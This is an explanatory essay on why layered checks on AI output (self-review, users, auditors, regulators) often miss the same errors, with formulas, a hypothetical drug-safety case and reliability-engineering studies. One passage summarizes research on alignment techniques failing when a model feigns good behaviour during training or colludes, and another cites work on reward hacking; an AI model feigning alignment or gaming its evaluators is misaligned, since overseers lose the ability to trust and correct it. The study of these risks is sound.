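# When the checks on an AI system miss the same errors: self-review, users, auditors and regulators

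## What the checks are and why shared errors defeat them

Organisations that use AI systems for serious work seldom trust the output without checks. A check is any step meant to catch an error before it does harm, whether a model, a person or an institution carries it out. In self-review, a model examines and corrects its own draft. A reviewer model, which can be a second model or a separate run of the same one, can also judge the draft. The later checks are the people who use the output, the auditors who inspect some of it, and the regulators who can demand changes or take a product off the market. Safety engineers call this layering of checks defence in depth, and nuclear plants have long depended on it.

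Every check has a miss rate, the share of real errors that it lets through. The people whom an error would harm care about the joint miss rate, the share of real errors that get past every check. The individual miss rates are not enough to calculate it, because it also depends on whether the checks miss the same errors.

### One safety report and four checks

Drug makers keep collecting reports of harm after a medicine reaches the market, and they pass them to a regulator. A hypothetical company uses a language model to write these reports. For each patient, the model reads the source documents (the hospital letter, laboratory results and prescriptions) and writes a one-page safety report that states what happened, how serious it was and whether the drug probably caused it. The model then reviews its own report, and a physician in the company's safety department reads and signs it. An auditor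 inspects a sample of signed reports twice a year. The regulator receives all the reports and looks for patterns across patients.

| Check | What it can see | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review by the model | The source documents and its own draft | Misread dates and doses, omissions, conclusions that the records do not support |
| The physician, as user | The draft, and the source documents if she opens them | Conclusions that make no medical sense |
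| The auditor | A sample of signed reports, the company's procedures, the source documents on request | Skipped steps, and reports that disagree with the records |
| The regulator | Every submitted report, and other firms' reports on similar drugs | A harm that shows only across many patients |

Suppose a patient's liver fails. The first page of his hospital letter mentions heavy drinking, and the fourth says he gave up alcohol two years ago. The model's report attributes the liver failure to alcohol and rates the drug an unlikely cause. On self-review, the model rereads the letter, weighs it the same way and keeps its conclusion. The physician sees a tidy report with a familiar explanation and signs it. The auditor confirms that the report is signed and cites the letter. The regulator records another case of alcoholic liver disease and does not add the case to the drug's count.

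All four checks ran, and nobody broke a rule. The physician could have opened the letter and the auditor could have asked for it, but both followed their usual practice and worked from the page the model had written.

### What a second check is worth

The usual argument for layering checks is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, meaning that one check missing an error doesn't change the chance that another will miss it. Of 1,000 faulty reports, the first check lets through 100, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through 1, for a joint miss rate of 0.1%. If the three checks instead always miss the same errors, the second and third catch none of the 100 reports that pass the first. The joint miss rate is then 10%, a hundred times higher, although each check's individual miss rate is unchanged.

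Advice on AI safety tends to recommend layered safeguards without calculating how much protection they add. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about security, where "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed, but the benefit depends heavily on how likely they are to do so.

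For two checks there is an exact answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive it for a pair of language models that judge the same false claims, but the algebra holds for any two checks:

joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

In the formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two checks' miss rates, and ρ is the error correlation, which is 0 when the misses are independent and rises as the misses coincide more often. To derive the formula, we score each real error 1 if a check misses it and 0 if the check catches it. The covariance of the two checks' scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁·p₂. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a score that equals 1 with probability p is √(p(1−p)). Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula.

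For two checks that each miss 10% of errors, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. At ρ = 0 the joint miss rate is 1%. At ρ = 0.3 it is 0.01 + 0.027, or 3.7%, so a correlation that many people would call modest nearly quadruples the number of errors that get past both checks. The second check then misses 37% of the errors the first one missed, although its miss rate over all errors is still 10%.

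The joint miss rate also cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, since an error that gets past both checks must get past the better one. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two checks have miss rates of 10% and 5%. Their joint miss rate is 0.5% if their errors are independent and 5% if they overlap completely. When two miss rates differ, ρ cannot reach 1, because the weaker check also misses some errors that the stronger one catches. At 10% and 5%, the highest possible ρ is about 0.69, and at that value the weaker check adds nothing, even though ρ is below 1.

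A change that reduces one term of the formula can increase the other. Suppose the drug maker replaces one of its two 10% checks with a more unusual one that halves the correlation, from 0.3 to 0.15, but misses 20% of errors. The joint miss rate is then 0.02 + 0.018, or 3.8%, which is no better than before. If the new check had brought ρ down to 0, the joint miss rate would have been 2%, and the company would have gained from the swap even though the new check misses more errors. Anyone choosing a check therefore needs to know both its miss rate and its correlation with the other checks. Estimating ρ requires case-by-case records of which errors each check missed, and few organisations can do it from the figures they normally keep.

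With three or more checks, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the checks fail together. Every pair can share a few misses even if no case gets past all the checks, or the pairs can all share the same misses. Reliability engineering has a cruder tool for this situation.

### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure happens when one cause makes several checks fail together. The term comes from hardware. In a 1986 study of software redundancy, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, in which each part was meant to cover for the other two.

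Engineers often describe the risk with one number, the beta factor. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables all its duplicates as well. If each of n checks has miss rate p and beta factor β, the joint miss rate is roughly

β·p + ((1−β)·p)ⁿ

Suppose each check has a 10% chance of missing an error (p = 10%), and 30% of that chance comes from a cause shared by all the checks (β = 0.3). The chance that two checks both miss the error is 3% from the shared cause plus 0.49% from separate failures, or about 3.5%. With three checks it is 3.03%, and with ten it is almost exactly 3%. Extra checks reduce only the part that comes from separate failures, so after the second or third check, the only way to do much better is to remove the shared cause or improve every check. The model simplifies by treating each failure as either private to one check or shared by all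 of them, while a real cause might disable three checks out of four. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from operating records. A drug maker with a new model has no such record and would have to build one.

The best-known picture of layered defences is the Swiss cheese model of the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) sets out the model for doctors, describing each defence as a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move. Harm follows when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from what Reason calls active failures, which are slips, lapses and broken rules by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. The effects of these failures are mostly short-lived. Other holes come from latent conditions, which are decisions by designers, managers and the writers of procedures. These can lie dormant for years and leave lasting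 holes, such as alarms that nobody trusts or procedures that nobody can follow.

People disagree about how random the holes in this picture are. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, reads them as opening and closing at random. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, lists the assumption of random failure as one reason safety science moved on. If the holes in each slice opened at random and independently of the other slices, the multiplication would be right, and three checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 0.1%. But the criticism fits the diagram better than Reason's text. Reason writes that mishaps are far from random and fall into recurrent patterns, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors "regardless of the people involved".

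A latent condition can also make the same hole in several slices. Suppose the invented drug maker has a coding manual, and one line in it tells staff to record alcohol as the cause of a liver injury whenever the patient's history includes heavy drinking. The company put the manual in the model's instructions, the physician learned the job from it, and the auditor tests reports for compliance with it. That line, perhaps written years before the company bought any AI, makes three of the four checks miss the same errors. In Reason's account, latent conditions, unlike slips, can be found and repaired before anyone comes to harm, but here that requires someone to read the manual looking for such lines.

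### How checks come to share their misses

A bad line in a manual is one shared cause among many. Most of them act through one of six routes:

- Two checks that learned from the same material have the same gaps in their knowledge, which is why the model that misjudged the liver case is likely to misjudge it again on review.
- Two checks that look at the same evidence lose the same facts, so that anything the model leaves out of its page is gone for everyone who reads only the page.
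- A check that sees another check's verdict tends to follow it, and people are especially prone to this when the verdict comes from a machine (automation bias).
- A developer who trains a model until its output passes a check removes the errors that the check can see and leaves the ones that it cannot.
- People who all gain from a quick and clean report, among them an auditor who hopes the company will hire him again, can overlook the same awkward finding without ever having agreed to.
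- Some cases are so hard that checks with nothing else in common miss them.

Hard cases produce overlapping errors even after a designer has removed every other cause of overlap. The clearest early evidence comes from Knight and Leveson, who tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

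Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, independent failures would produce only about 0.0002 such inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, and their answers were similar.

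These were students writing Pascal in the 1980s, and the size of the effect may not carry over to language models or safety physicians. The mechanism does carry over, because it is partly arithmetic. Suppose that 90% of the errors in drug reports are easy and each of two checks misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each check misses 55% of them. Each check then misses 10% of all errors. Suppose also that the checks are separate, so that on any given error one check's result has no influence on the other's. Together they still miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of all errors, more than three times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. In the two-check formula, this gives a ρ of 0.25, even though the checks have no contact with each other.

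Eckhardt and Lee proved a general result of this kind for software in 1985. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that teams deliberately develop by different methods, and found that these differences make simultaneous failures less likely. In the drug case, a fact on page four of a letter is hard to spot for anyone who reads a summary but easy for a clerk who searches the letters for stop dates. Adding a second physician who reads the same page in the same way would help much less than adding the clerk.

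### Dung and Mai on overlapping failure modes

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to the methods that AI developers use to make models safe. One safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but if their failures are perfectly correlated the risk is 0.1, ten times that of the single technique. The protection from defence in depth therefore depends on how much the techniques share failure modes, which Dung and Mai define as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails where the others do.

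Dung and Mai then judge seven alignment techniques (ways of training or building a model so that it does not cause harm) against seven general failure modes. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way developers already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from another model's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. In their assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that starts to feign good behaviour early in training and tasks on which judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal activity, cover each other's weak points better. Yet both remain vulnerable to a model that learns the wrong general lesson from its safety training, a failure mode that Dung and Mai assign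 to six of the seven techniques.

Their work is a theoretical analysis, and the marks in the grid are the two authors' judgments, which they call exploratory and uncertain. Some marks conflict with the accompanying text. For example, the grid shows iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker models, as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. A shared mark means that two techniques are at risk under the same condition. It doesn't establish a correlation, because it doesn't show how often that condition arises or how often both techniques then fail.

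The argument about overlap applies to any set of safeguards, but the grid is narrower. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so the grid contains no measurement of a physician, an auditor or a regulator. They suggest that the approaches they set aside are promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques in the grid. That is a reasonable hope, but very different checks can still miss the same errors. The auditor in the invented case has a different employer, training and duties from the model, yet he passed the liver report because he was reading the model's account of it.

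## Finding what the checks share and measuring the overlap

Nobody could tell from the auditor's job description or miss rate that he depends on the model's page. Somebody has to trace what each check reads back to its source to find the dependence, then count how often two checks miss the same error to measure its effect. Nuclear engineers have done this kind of tracing for decades, and their method applies here with small changes.

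### Listing what each check depends on

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, keeps a database of events at American power plants, going back to 1980, in which one cause disabled several components. Its guide for the analysts who classify these events, *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), separates the root cause from the coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason why a component failed. The coupling factor is whatever the failed components had in common that exposed them all to that cause. (The NRC speaks of common-cause failure. It considers "common-mode failure" imprecise, because the term describes only the symptom.)

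The guide sorts coupling factors into five classes. The middle column lists real events, and the last column gives a counterpart for checks on an AI system.

| Coupling factor | Event at a reactor | Counterpart among checks |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of manufacture or installation | Two diesel generators failed because the manufacturing process had left their roll pins brittle | Two reviewer models that learned from the same data |
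| Design | Two pumps drawing from the top of a supply pipe lost suction to trapped air, while a third, drawing from the side, was unaffected | A physician and an auditor who both read the model's page |
| Maintenance | The bearings of two cooling pumps failed eleven days apart, both because of misaligned motors | One team that writes and updates the instructions for every check |
| Operation | An error in a written procedure led staff to set the speed controls of two pumps wrongly | A coding manual that several checks follow |
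| Environment | Abrasive particles in sea water wore out three of four pumps | A reporting deadline that shortens every review |

In the design example, the pump that kept working was part of the same system as the other two but took its water from a different place. In the drug case, the physician, the auditor and the regulator are all like the two pumps that failed.

For checks on an AI system, the search for coupling factors comes down to five questions. What evidence does the check read? Who supplied it? Which tools and models does the check use? Does it see earlier verdicts? Who pays for it? The invented drug maker might answer them like this:

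| Check | Evidence it reads | Who supplied it | Tools and models | Earlier verdicts it sees | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Source documents and the draft | The hospital, and the model itself | The same model, with the coding manual in its instructions | Its own conclusion | The company |
| Physician | The one-page report | The model | The coding manual, from her training | The model's conclusion | The company |
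| Auditor | A sample of signed reports | The model, through the company | The coding manual, as his standard | The model's conclusion and the physician's signature | The company |
| Regulator | All submitted reports | The model, through the company | Its own database | The signed conclusion | The state, partly from industry fees |

The entries should describe an ordinary working day. In a list compiled from the company's procedures, the physician would appear to read the hospital letter, because the procedures let her open it. The document system's access log would show whether she does. Identifying the supplier also takes some tracing, because the company that gives the regulator its reports got them from the model.

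Anything that appears in several rows could make those checks fail together. Here the model's page and the coding manual each appear in at least three rows. But a shared entry doesn't show how often the checks will fail together, and a long list of shared entries can make the risk look greater than it is. Another NRC report, on the commission's own plant risk models, warns that uncertainties in its methods could in some cases overstate the potential for common-cause failure.

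The distinction between root cause and coupling factor matters when the company decides what to fix. Removing root causes makes each component more reliable, but the NRC points out that it doesn't necessarily reduce the fraction of failures that components share. If the company taught its model to read long letters better, fewer reports would contain errors, but the remaining errors would still go to three checks that never see the letter. Sending the letters to the auditor would break the coupling, even if the model kept misreading them.

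### Running every check on the same seeded errors

The company can't get the counts it needs from its normal records. A later check never receives the errors that an earlier check corrected, so nobody knows whether it would have caught them. An error that every check missed doesn't appear in the records until someone finds it another way.

A tester can avoid this problem by planting errors. She takes reports she knows are correct, inserts a mistake into each, and gives them all to every check, including reports that an earlier check would normally have removed. She also includes some unaltered reports to detect false alarms, because a check that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. She decides beforehand what counts as a catch, for example naming the planted error but not complaining about the wording.

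Suppose she plants 200 errors. Check A misses 40 of them, check B misses 30, and 18 get past both.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| A catches | 12 | 148 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The miss rates are 20% and 15%, so independent checks would both miss 3% of the errors, which is 6 of the 200. The real number is three times that. Solving the two-check formula for the error correlation gives

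ρ = (0.09 − 0.03) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.42

With these miss rates, ρ could not exceed 0.84 even if A missed everything B misses, so the overlap is about halfway between none and total.

A company that already has B and is deciding whether to pay for A will probably care more about the second row of the table. A catches 80% of all errors, so if the checks were independent, it would catch 24 of the 30 errors that B misses. It catches only 12, or 40%. Gorbett and colleagues call this fraction the coverage, which is the share of the errors missed by the better check that the other check catches.

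ρ should be calculated only from the faulty reports. Two checks will usually agree about reports that contain no error, and that agreement is little evidence of whether they miss the same errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates the correlations separately for good and bad items. For some pairs of models, the errors are more strongly correlated on the bad items.

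If B normally sees A's verdict, the tester needs to run the test twice, once with B blind to the verdict and once with B seeing it as usual. The two runs need different but comparable sets of errors, so that nobody remembers the answers. The difference in joint misses between the runs measures how many more errors get past both checks when B sees the verdict. A company that ran only the blind test would underestimate how many errors both checks miss in normal use.

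With three or more checks, the tester should record which checks missed each error, then count the errors that all of them missed. Pairwise figures don't determine this count. Suppose three checks each miss 20 of 100 errors and every pair shares 8 misses, so that ρ is 0.25 for each pair. In one possible case, 8 errors get past all three checks and 36 get past exactly one. In another, no errors get past all three, 24 get past exactly two, and 12 get past exactly one. Every pair has the same table in both cases, but 8% of errors reach the patient in the first case and none do in the second.

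A statistical model fitted to the pairs can go wrong in the same way. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) considers a situation in which all the language models fail on the same fixed share of cases. A standard statistical model of correlated errors, fitted to match exactly how often two language models fail together, predicts that the rate at which they all fail together will fall towards zero as more are added. The actual rate levels off at the fixed share, so the estimate eventually gets worse with each language model added.

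### Hard cases or a shared cause

A ρ of 0.42 doesn't show why A and B overlap. They may share a source or a manual, or they may both miss some errors because those errors are hard to see. If they share a source, the company can give one of them a different source. Changing the source won't help much if the errors are hard to see, and the company then needs a check that can easily catch them.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much overlap difficulty produces by itself. They imagined a population of programmers who could each have written a given program. For every input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of these programmers whose program would get x wrong. Two programs drawn at random from the population both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs their joint failure rate is the average of θ². Multiplying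 the two overall failure rates gives the square of the average of θ instead. The difference between the average of a square and the square of an average is the variance, so

joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Failures are therefore independent only if the variance is zero, which means that every input that occurs is equally hard. This is true even if the programmers work in complete isolation, because isolation makes the choice of programs independent but doesn't stop the failures from clustering on the hard inputs.

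The same algebra explains why two separate checks overlapped in the earlier example of easy and hard drug reports. For simplicity, suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and two checks each miss 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones, independently within each class. Each check misses 20% of errors overall, so if their misses were also independent overall, 4% of errors would get past both. The actual share is (0.02² + 0.38²)/2, or 7.24%. The excess of 3.24 percentage points is the variance of the difficulty, and dividing it by 0.2 × 0.8 gives a ρ of about 0.20.

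Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs, written separately by students at two universities, on a million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates predict that two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, roughly 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Shared classrooms don't seem to explain the excess, since in the preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities.

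Some of the faults also show that programs can share a mistake and still rarely fail on the same inputs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer works with limited precision. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. An analyst with only a list of the mistakes couldn't have told which would affect the joint failure rate more.

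Advocates of multi-version software criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misdescribing the work. Knight and Leveson had originally rejected independence only for this one application. They wrote that redundant programs might still reach the required reliability if engineers used more of them and allowed for the overlap.

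Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the same kind of 200-case entrance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The failures were concentrated in two of the fifteen conditions each program has to evaluate. Both concern the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

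Programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 87 of the 158 cross-agent pairs in which both programs failed at least once. The result fits what Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had concluded from faults in the students' programs, that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 when Ron and colleagues let every possible trio decide by majority vote. Most of the gain came from outvoting programs whose faults the other two didn't share. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. But at the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and trios still failed 419 times, so voting did almost nothing to reduce the failures that the programs shared.

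For checks A and B, the tester can estimate how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. She sorts the 200 errors by difficulty and counts the misses again within each group. Suppose there are 100 easy errors and 100 hard ones. A misses 4 easy errors and 36 hard ones, and B misses 3 easy errors and 27 hard ones. If the checks missed errors independently within each group, the expected number of joint misses would be 0.12 among the easy errors and 9.72 among the hard ones, or about 10 in all. Difficulty accounts for the rise from 6 to 10, and the other 8 joint misses need another explanation.

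She can't sort by A's and B's results, because that would be circular. She might instead sort by the page on which the decisive fact appears, or by how long an outside reader takes to find it. Two groups are crude, so some of the remaining 8 may still be due to difficulty that the sorting didn't capture.

Matching wrong answers are another clue to what the checks share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) splits the overlap between two models into two parts. Joint failure is how often both models are wrong, among the cases where at least one is wrong. Error agreement is how often their wrong answers match when both are wrong. Joint failure still partly reflects how hard the questions are. In the A and B example, at least one check misses each of 52 errors and both miss 18 of them, so joint failure is 18/52, or 35%. If both checks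 accepted the same false explanation in 15 of those 18 cases, error agreement would be 83%.

High error agreement suggests a common source, since two readers who are confused by a difficult file could make different mistakes. It isn't proof, because a hospital letter that mentions heavy drinking on the first page can lead everyone to the same mistake, including readers who have never seen the coding manual.

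Changing the suspected cause gives stronger evidence. The drug maker could give the physician the hospital letters for a random half of the seeded reports. If she and the model share fewer misses in that half, the missing letters helped cause the overlap.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) applies this method to panels of three AI reviewers that fail when at least two reviewers fail. The experiment introduces one shared fault at a time: a wrong observation, retrieved document, tool result, derivation or computation. A shared false observation raised the panel's failure rate on 450 unsafe tasks from 0.4% to 99.6%. A shared computation fault had the smallest effect of the five, raising the rate from 0.2% to 82.2%.

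With the false observation present, two of the reviewers failed on 92.7% and 95.8% of tasks. If these failures were independent, both reviewers would fail on 88.8% of tasks, and the measured joint rate was 88.4%. So given the false observation, their failures are close to independent, and no further cause is needed to explain the overlap.

### What agreement can show without known answers

Seeded errors come with known answers, but live cases usually don't. Gorbett and colleagues show how to use agreement between two checks to prove that they share some errors without knowing any of the right answers, though agreement is only a limited substitute for those answers.

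For each claim, a tester writes a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. Each check judges the two claims separately. A check that accepts both has contradicted itself and accepted a false claim, although the tester may not know which one is false. If two checks each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the rate at which both checks accept the false claim can be higher but not lower.

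In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The true rate of shared error is 10%, and the floor is 6%. Anyone can verify those 6 errors without doing the arithmetic, because the models accept two claims that contradict each other. In the other 4 pairs, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so their answers are consistent.

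The liver case would fall into this blind spot. A check that stopped reading at page one would reject the claim "The hospital letter says that the patient gave up alcohol" and accept the claim "The hospital letter does not say that the patient gave up alcohol". Both answers would be wrong but consistent with each other, and any other check that stopped there would give the same answers.

No analysis of the verdicts alone could recover these cases, because swapping which claim in a pair is true would leave the verdicts unchanged but turn a shared error into a shared correct answer. The verdicts do set an upper limit, since two checks can't share more errors than there are pairs on which they accept the same claim. But that limit is so loose that it is nearly useless. For the models' text answers, the median limit ranged from 71% to 94% across datasets, while the actual rate of shared error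 ranged from 2% to 33%.

The floor reveals more for some kinds of check than for others. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their answers. A model that has learned to answer complementary questions consistently will have a floor near zero, however often it is wrong. The complementary questions also need careful wording. "The drug caused the injury" and "Alcohol caused the injury" could both be true or both be false, so a check that accepted both might have made no error.

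Scores, like verdicts, can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for scores in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. A judge's score is the true quality plus the judge's error. If the quality were higher by any amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. Suppose three judges give a report 8, 8 and 7. The report may deserve an 8, with one judge slightly too strict, or a 3, with all three far too generous. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, and the judges disagree by the same amount in both.

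Something outside the panel has to settle the matter, such as a known answer, a laboratory result or a later diagnosis. This outside anchor can also be wrong. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in a single anchor look exactly like an error that all the judges share, because whenever the anchor is wrong, every judge seems to be wrong by the same amount. They suggest using two anchors whose errors are unrelated. The tester measures every judge's error against each anchor, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements, in which the anchors' errors cancel out. An exact verifier and a separate judge make a better pair than two similar language models.

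The drug maker should also watch for the opposite problem. If the physician who writes the answer key learned her job from the same coding manual, she will mark the shared error as correct, and it won't be counted.

Disagreement can still help decide where to look for errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models predict how people in 12 countries answered 60 survey questions, and compared the predictions with the real answers. Errors tended to be larger where the models disagreed more, especially for differences between two countries. But 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models, and disagreement doesn't measure that part.

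Zerhoudi then simulated having people review the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement. Among the remaining comparisons on which the data allowed a clear judgment, the share with unacceptable errors fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. This is a sensible way to choose cases if people can review only a fifth of them, but it would be a mistake to treat the rest as safe because the models agreed.

### The effective number of checks

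When n judges have errors of equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would do the same work:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula is based on how much an average improves as judges are added. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n independent judges has an error variance of σ²/n. If the judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number of judges is the k for which σ²/k equals this variance. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction, which Afrin and Shihab trace to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on samples in which people from the same cluster resemble one another.

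With the measured ρ of 0.42, checks A and B are equivalent to 2/1.42, or about 1.4 independent checks. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more checks with the same correlation could not bring the total above 2.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts this limit at about 2.6 for a panel of nine language-model judges.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives an extreme case. Twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their random errors average out to 29% of a single evaluator's, so the panel's scores are much steadier than one evaluator's but almost as biased. Someone who mistook steadiness for accuracy would overestimate how much better the panel is than a single evaluator.

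The formula applies to judges whose scores are averaged. With most safety checks, any one check can stop a faulty report, so the protection depends on how often they all miss the same error. The formula is too optimistic when misses are rare. If two checks each miss 1% of errors and have a ρ of 0.3, the formula treats them as equivalent to 1.54 independent checks. Their joint miss rate is 0.307%, which is equivalent to only 1.26 independent checks that each miss 1% of errors. Where one objection is enough to stop a report, directly counting the errors that every check missed is more reliable than using the formula.

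Other definitions of the effective number give different results. Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a fixed panel of 32 language-model judges with human annotators on three tasks. The panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 annotators when matched by the size of its errors, and between 4.2 and 6.5 when matched by how varied its errors were. A company that quotes an effective number should therefore say how it calculated it.

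### How the measurement misleads

The most serious problem is that seeded errors may not resemble real ones. A tester in a hurry will swap two digits in a dose or change a date, and most checks will catch it. The errors that checks miss in practice are more like the liver case, where the false conclusion is the plausible one. Knight and Leveson found that the faults shared by several programs were generally far more obscure than the others. They suggested that compilers and tests may catch the unusual slips but leave the misconceptions that many people share.

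In the two-class example, a tester who plants only easy errors would measure a joint miss rate of 0.04%, because each check misses 2% of them and the misses are independent. The joint miss rate on the real mixture of easy and hard errors is 7.24%, about 180 times as high. Copies of real past errors are better errors to plant, particularly those found outside the checks, such as through a later diagnosis or a lawsuit. A sample of errors that the checks caught would leave out the ones they all miss.

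Small samples are also misleading, even when the seeds are good. With 18 joint misses among 200 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14% for the joint miss rate and from about 0.26 to 0.58 for ρ. A sample this size is enough to reject independence but not to distinguish between two candidate reviewers whose correlations are 0.35 and 0.45.

The problem is worse with good checks, because they produce so few misses to count. If A and B each miss 5% of errors and are independent, the expected number of joint misses in 200 errors is only half of one. A tester who finds none can't conclude that the checks are independent, since a joint miss rate of 1.5%, six times the rate under independence, would also produce no joint misses about one time in twenty. Estimates of ρ also become unstable. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*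 reports this for models that vote nearly the same way on every item.

No practical experiment is large enough for very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one error in 10,000 gets past both checks, the tester would need about 30,000 seeded errors, none of them missed by both checks. Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, at the reliability such software needs, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and that the informal arguments for this assumption are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

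A third way to make the checks look better than they are is to count "refer to a human" as a catch. When programs disagree, a system can detect the problem and pass control to a higher authority. Eckhardt and Lee counted these cases as failures, cautiously assuming that the authority would be unable to cope. That is too strict for some systems. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that runs two programs side by side and turns the signals red if their results differ, which at least stops the trains. A drug safety report has no similar safe default, because somebody still has to decide what caused the liver failure.

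The tester should therefore record a referral as a separate outcome and follow it to the final decision. Suppose 50 of B's 170 catches were referrals to the physician, who read the same one-page report and approved 20 of them. B and the physician together then missed 50 errors, up from the 30 first counted for B alone. If A also missed 12 of those 20, the number of errors that got past everyone rises from 18 to 30.

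## Judging a model's review of its own work

Self-review is the cheapest check to add, because it takes only one more request to a model the company already runs. It also has more in common with the work it checks than any later check does, because the same model writes and reviews the draft, and when reviewing it usually has the same documents and instructions, along with its own conclusion. Unlike an auditor, the model can rewrite the draft, so it can introduce errors as well as remove them.

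### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. When it reviews its answers, it corrects 30% of its 200 errors, a gain of 60, and changes 5% of its 800 right answers to wrong ones, a loss of 40. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If it instead changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, it loses 80 and its accuracy falls to 78%, so it would have done better without the review.

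If a is the accuracy before review, c the share of errors that the review corrects and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

accuracy after review = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

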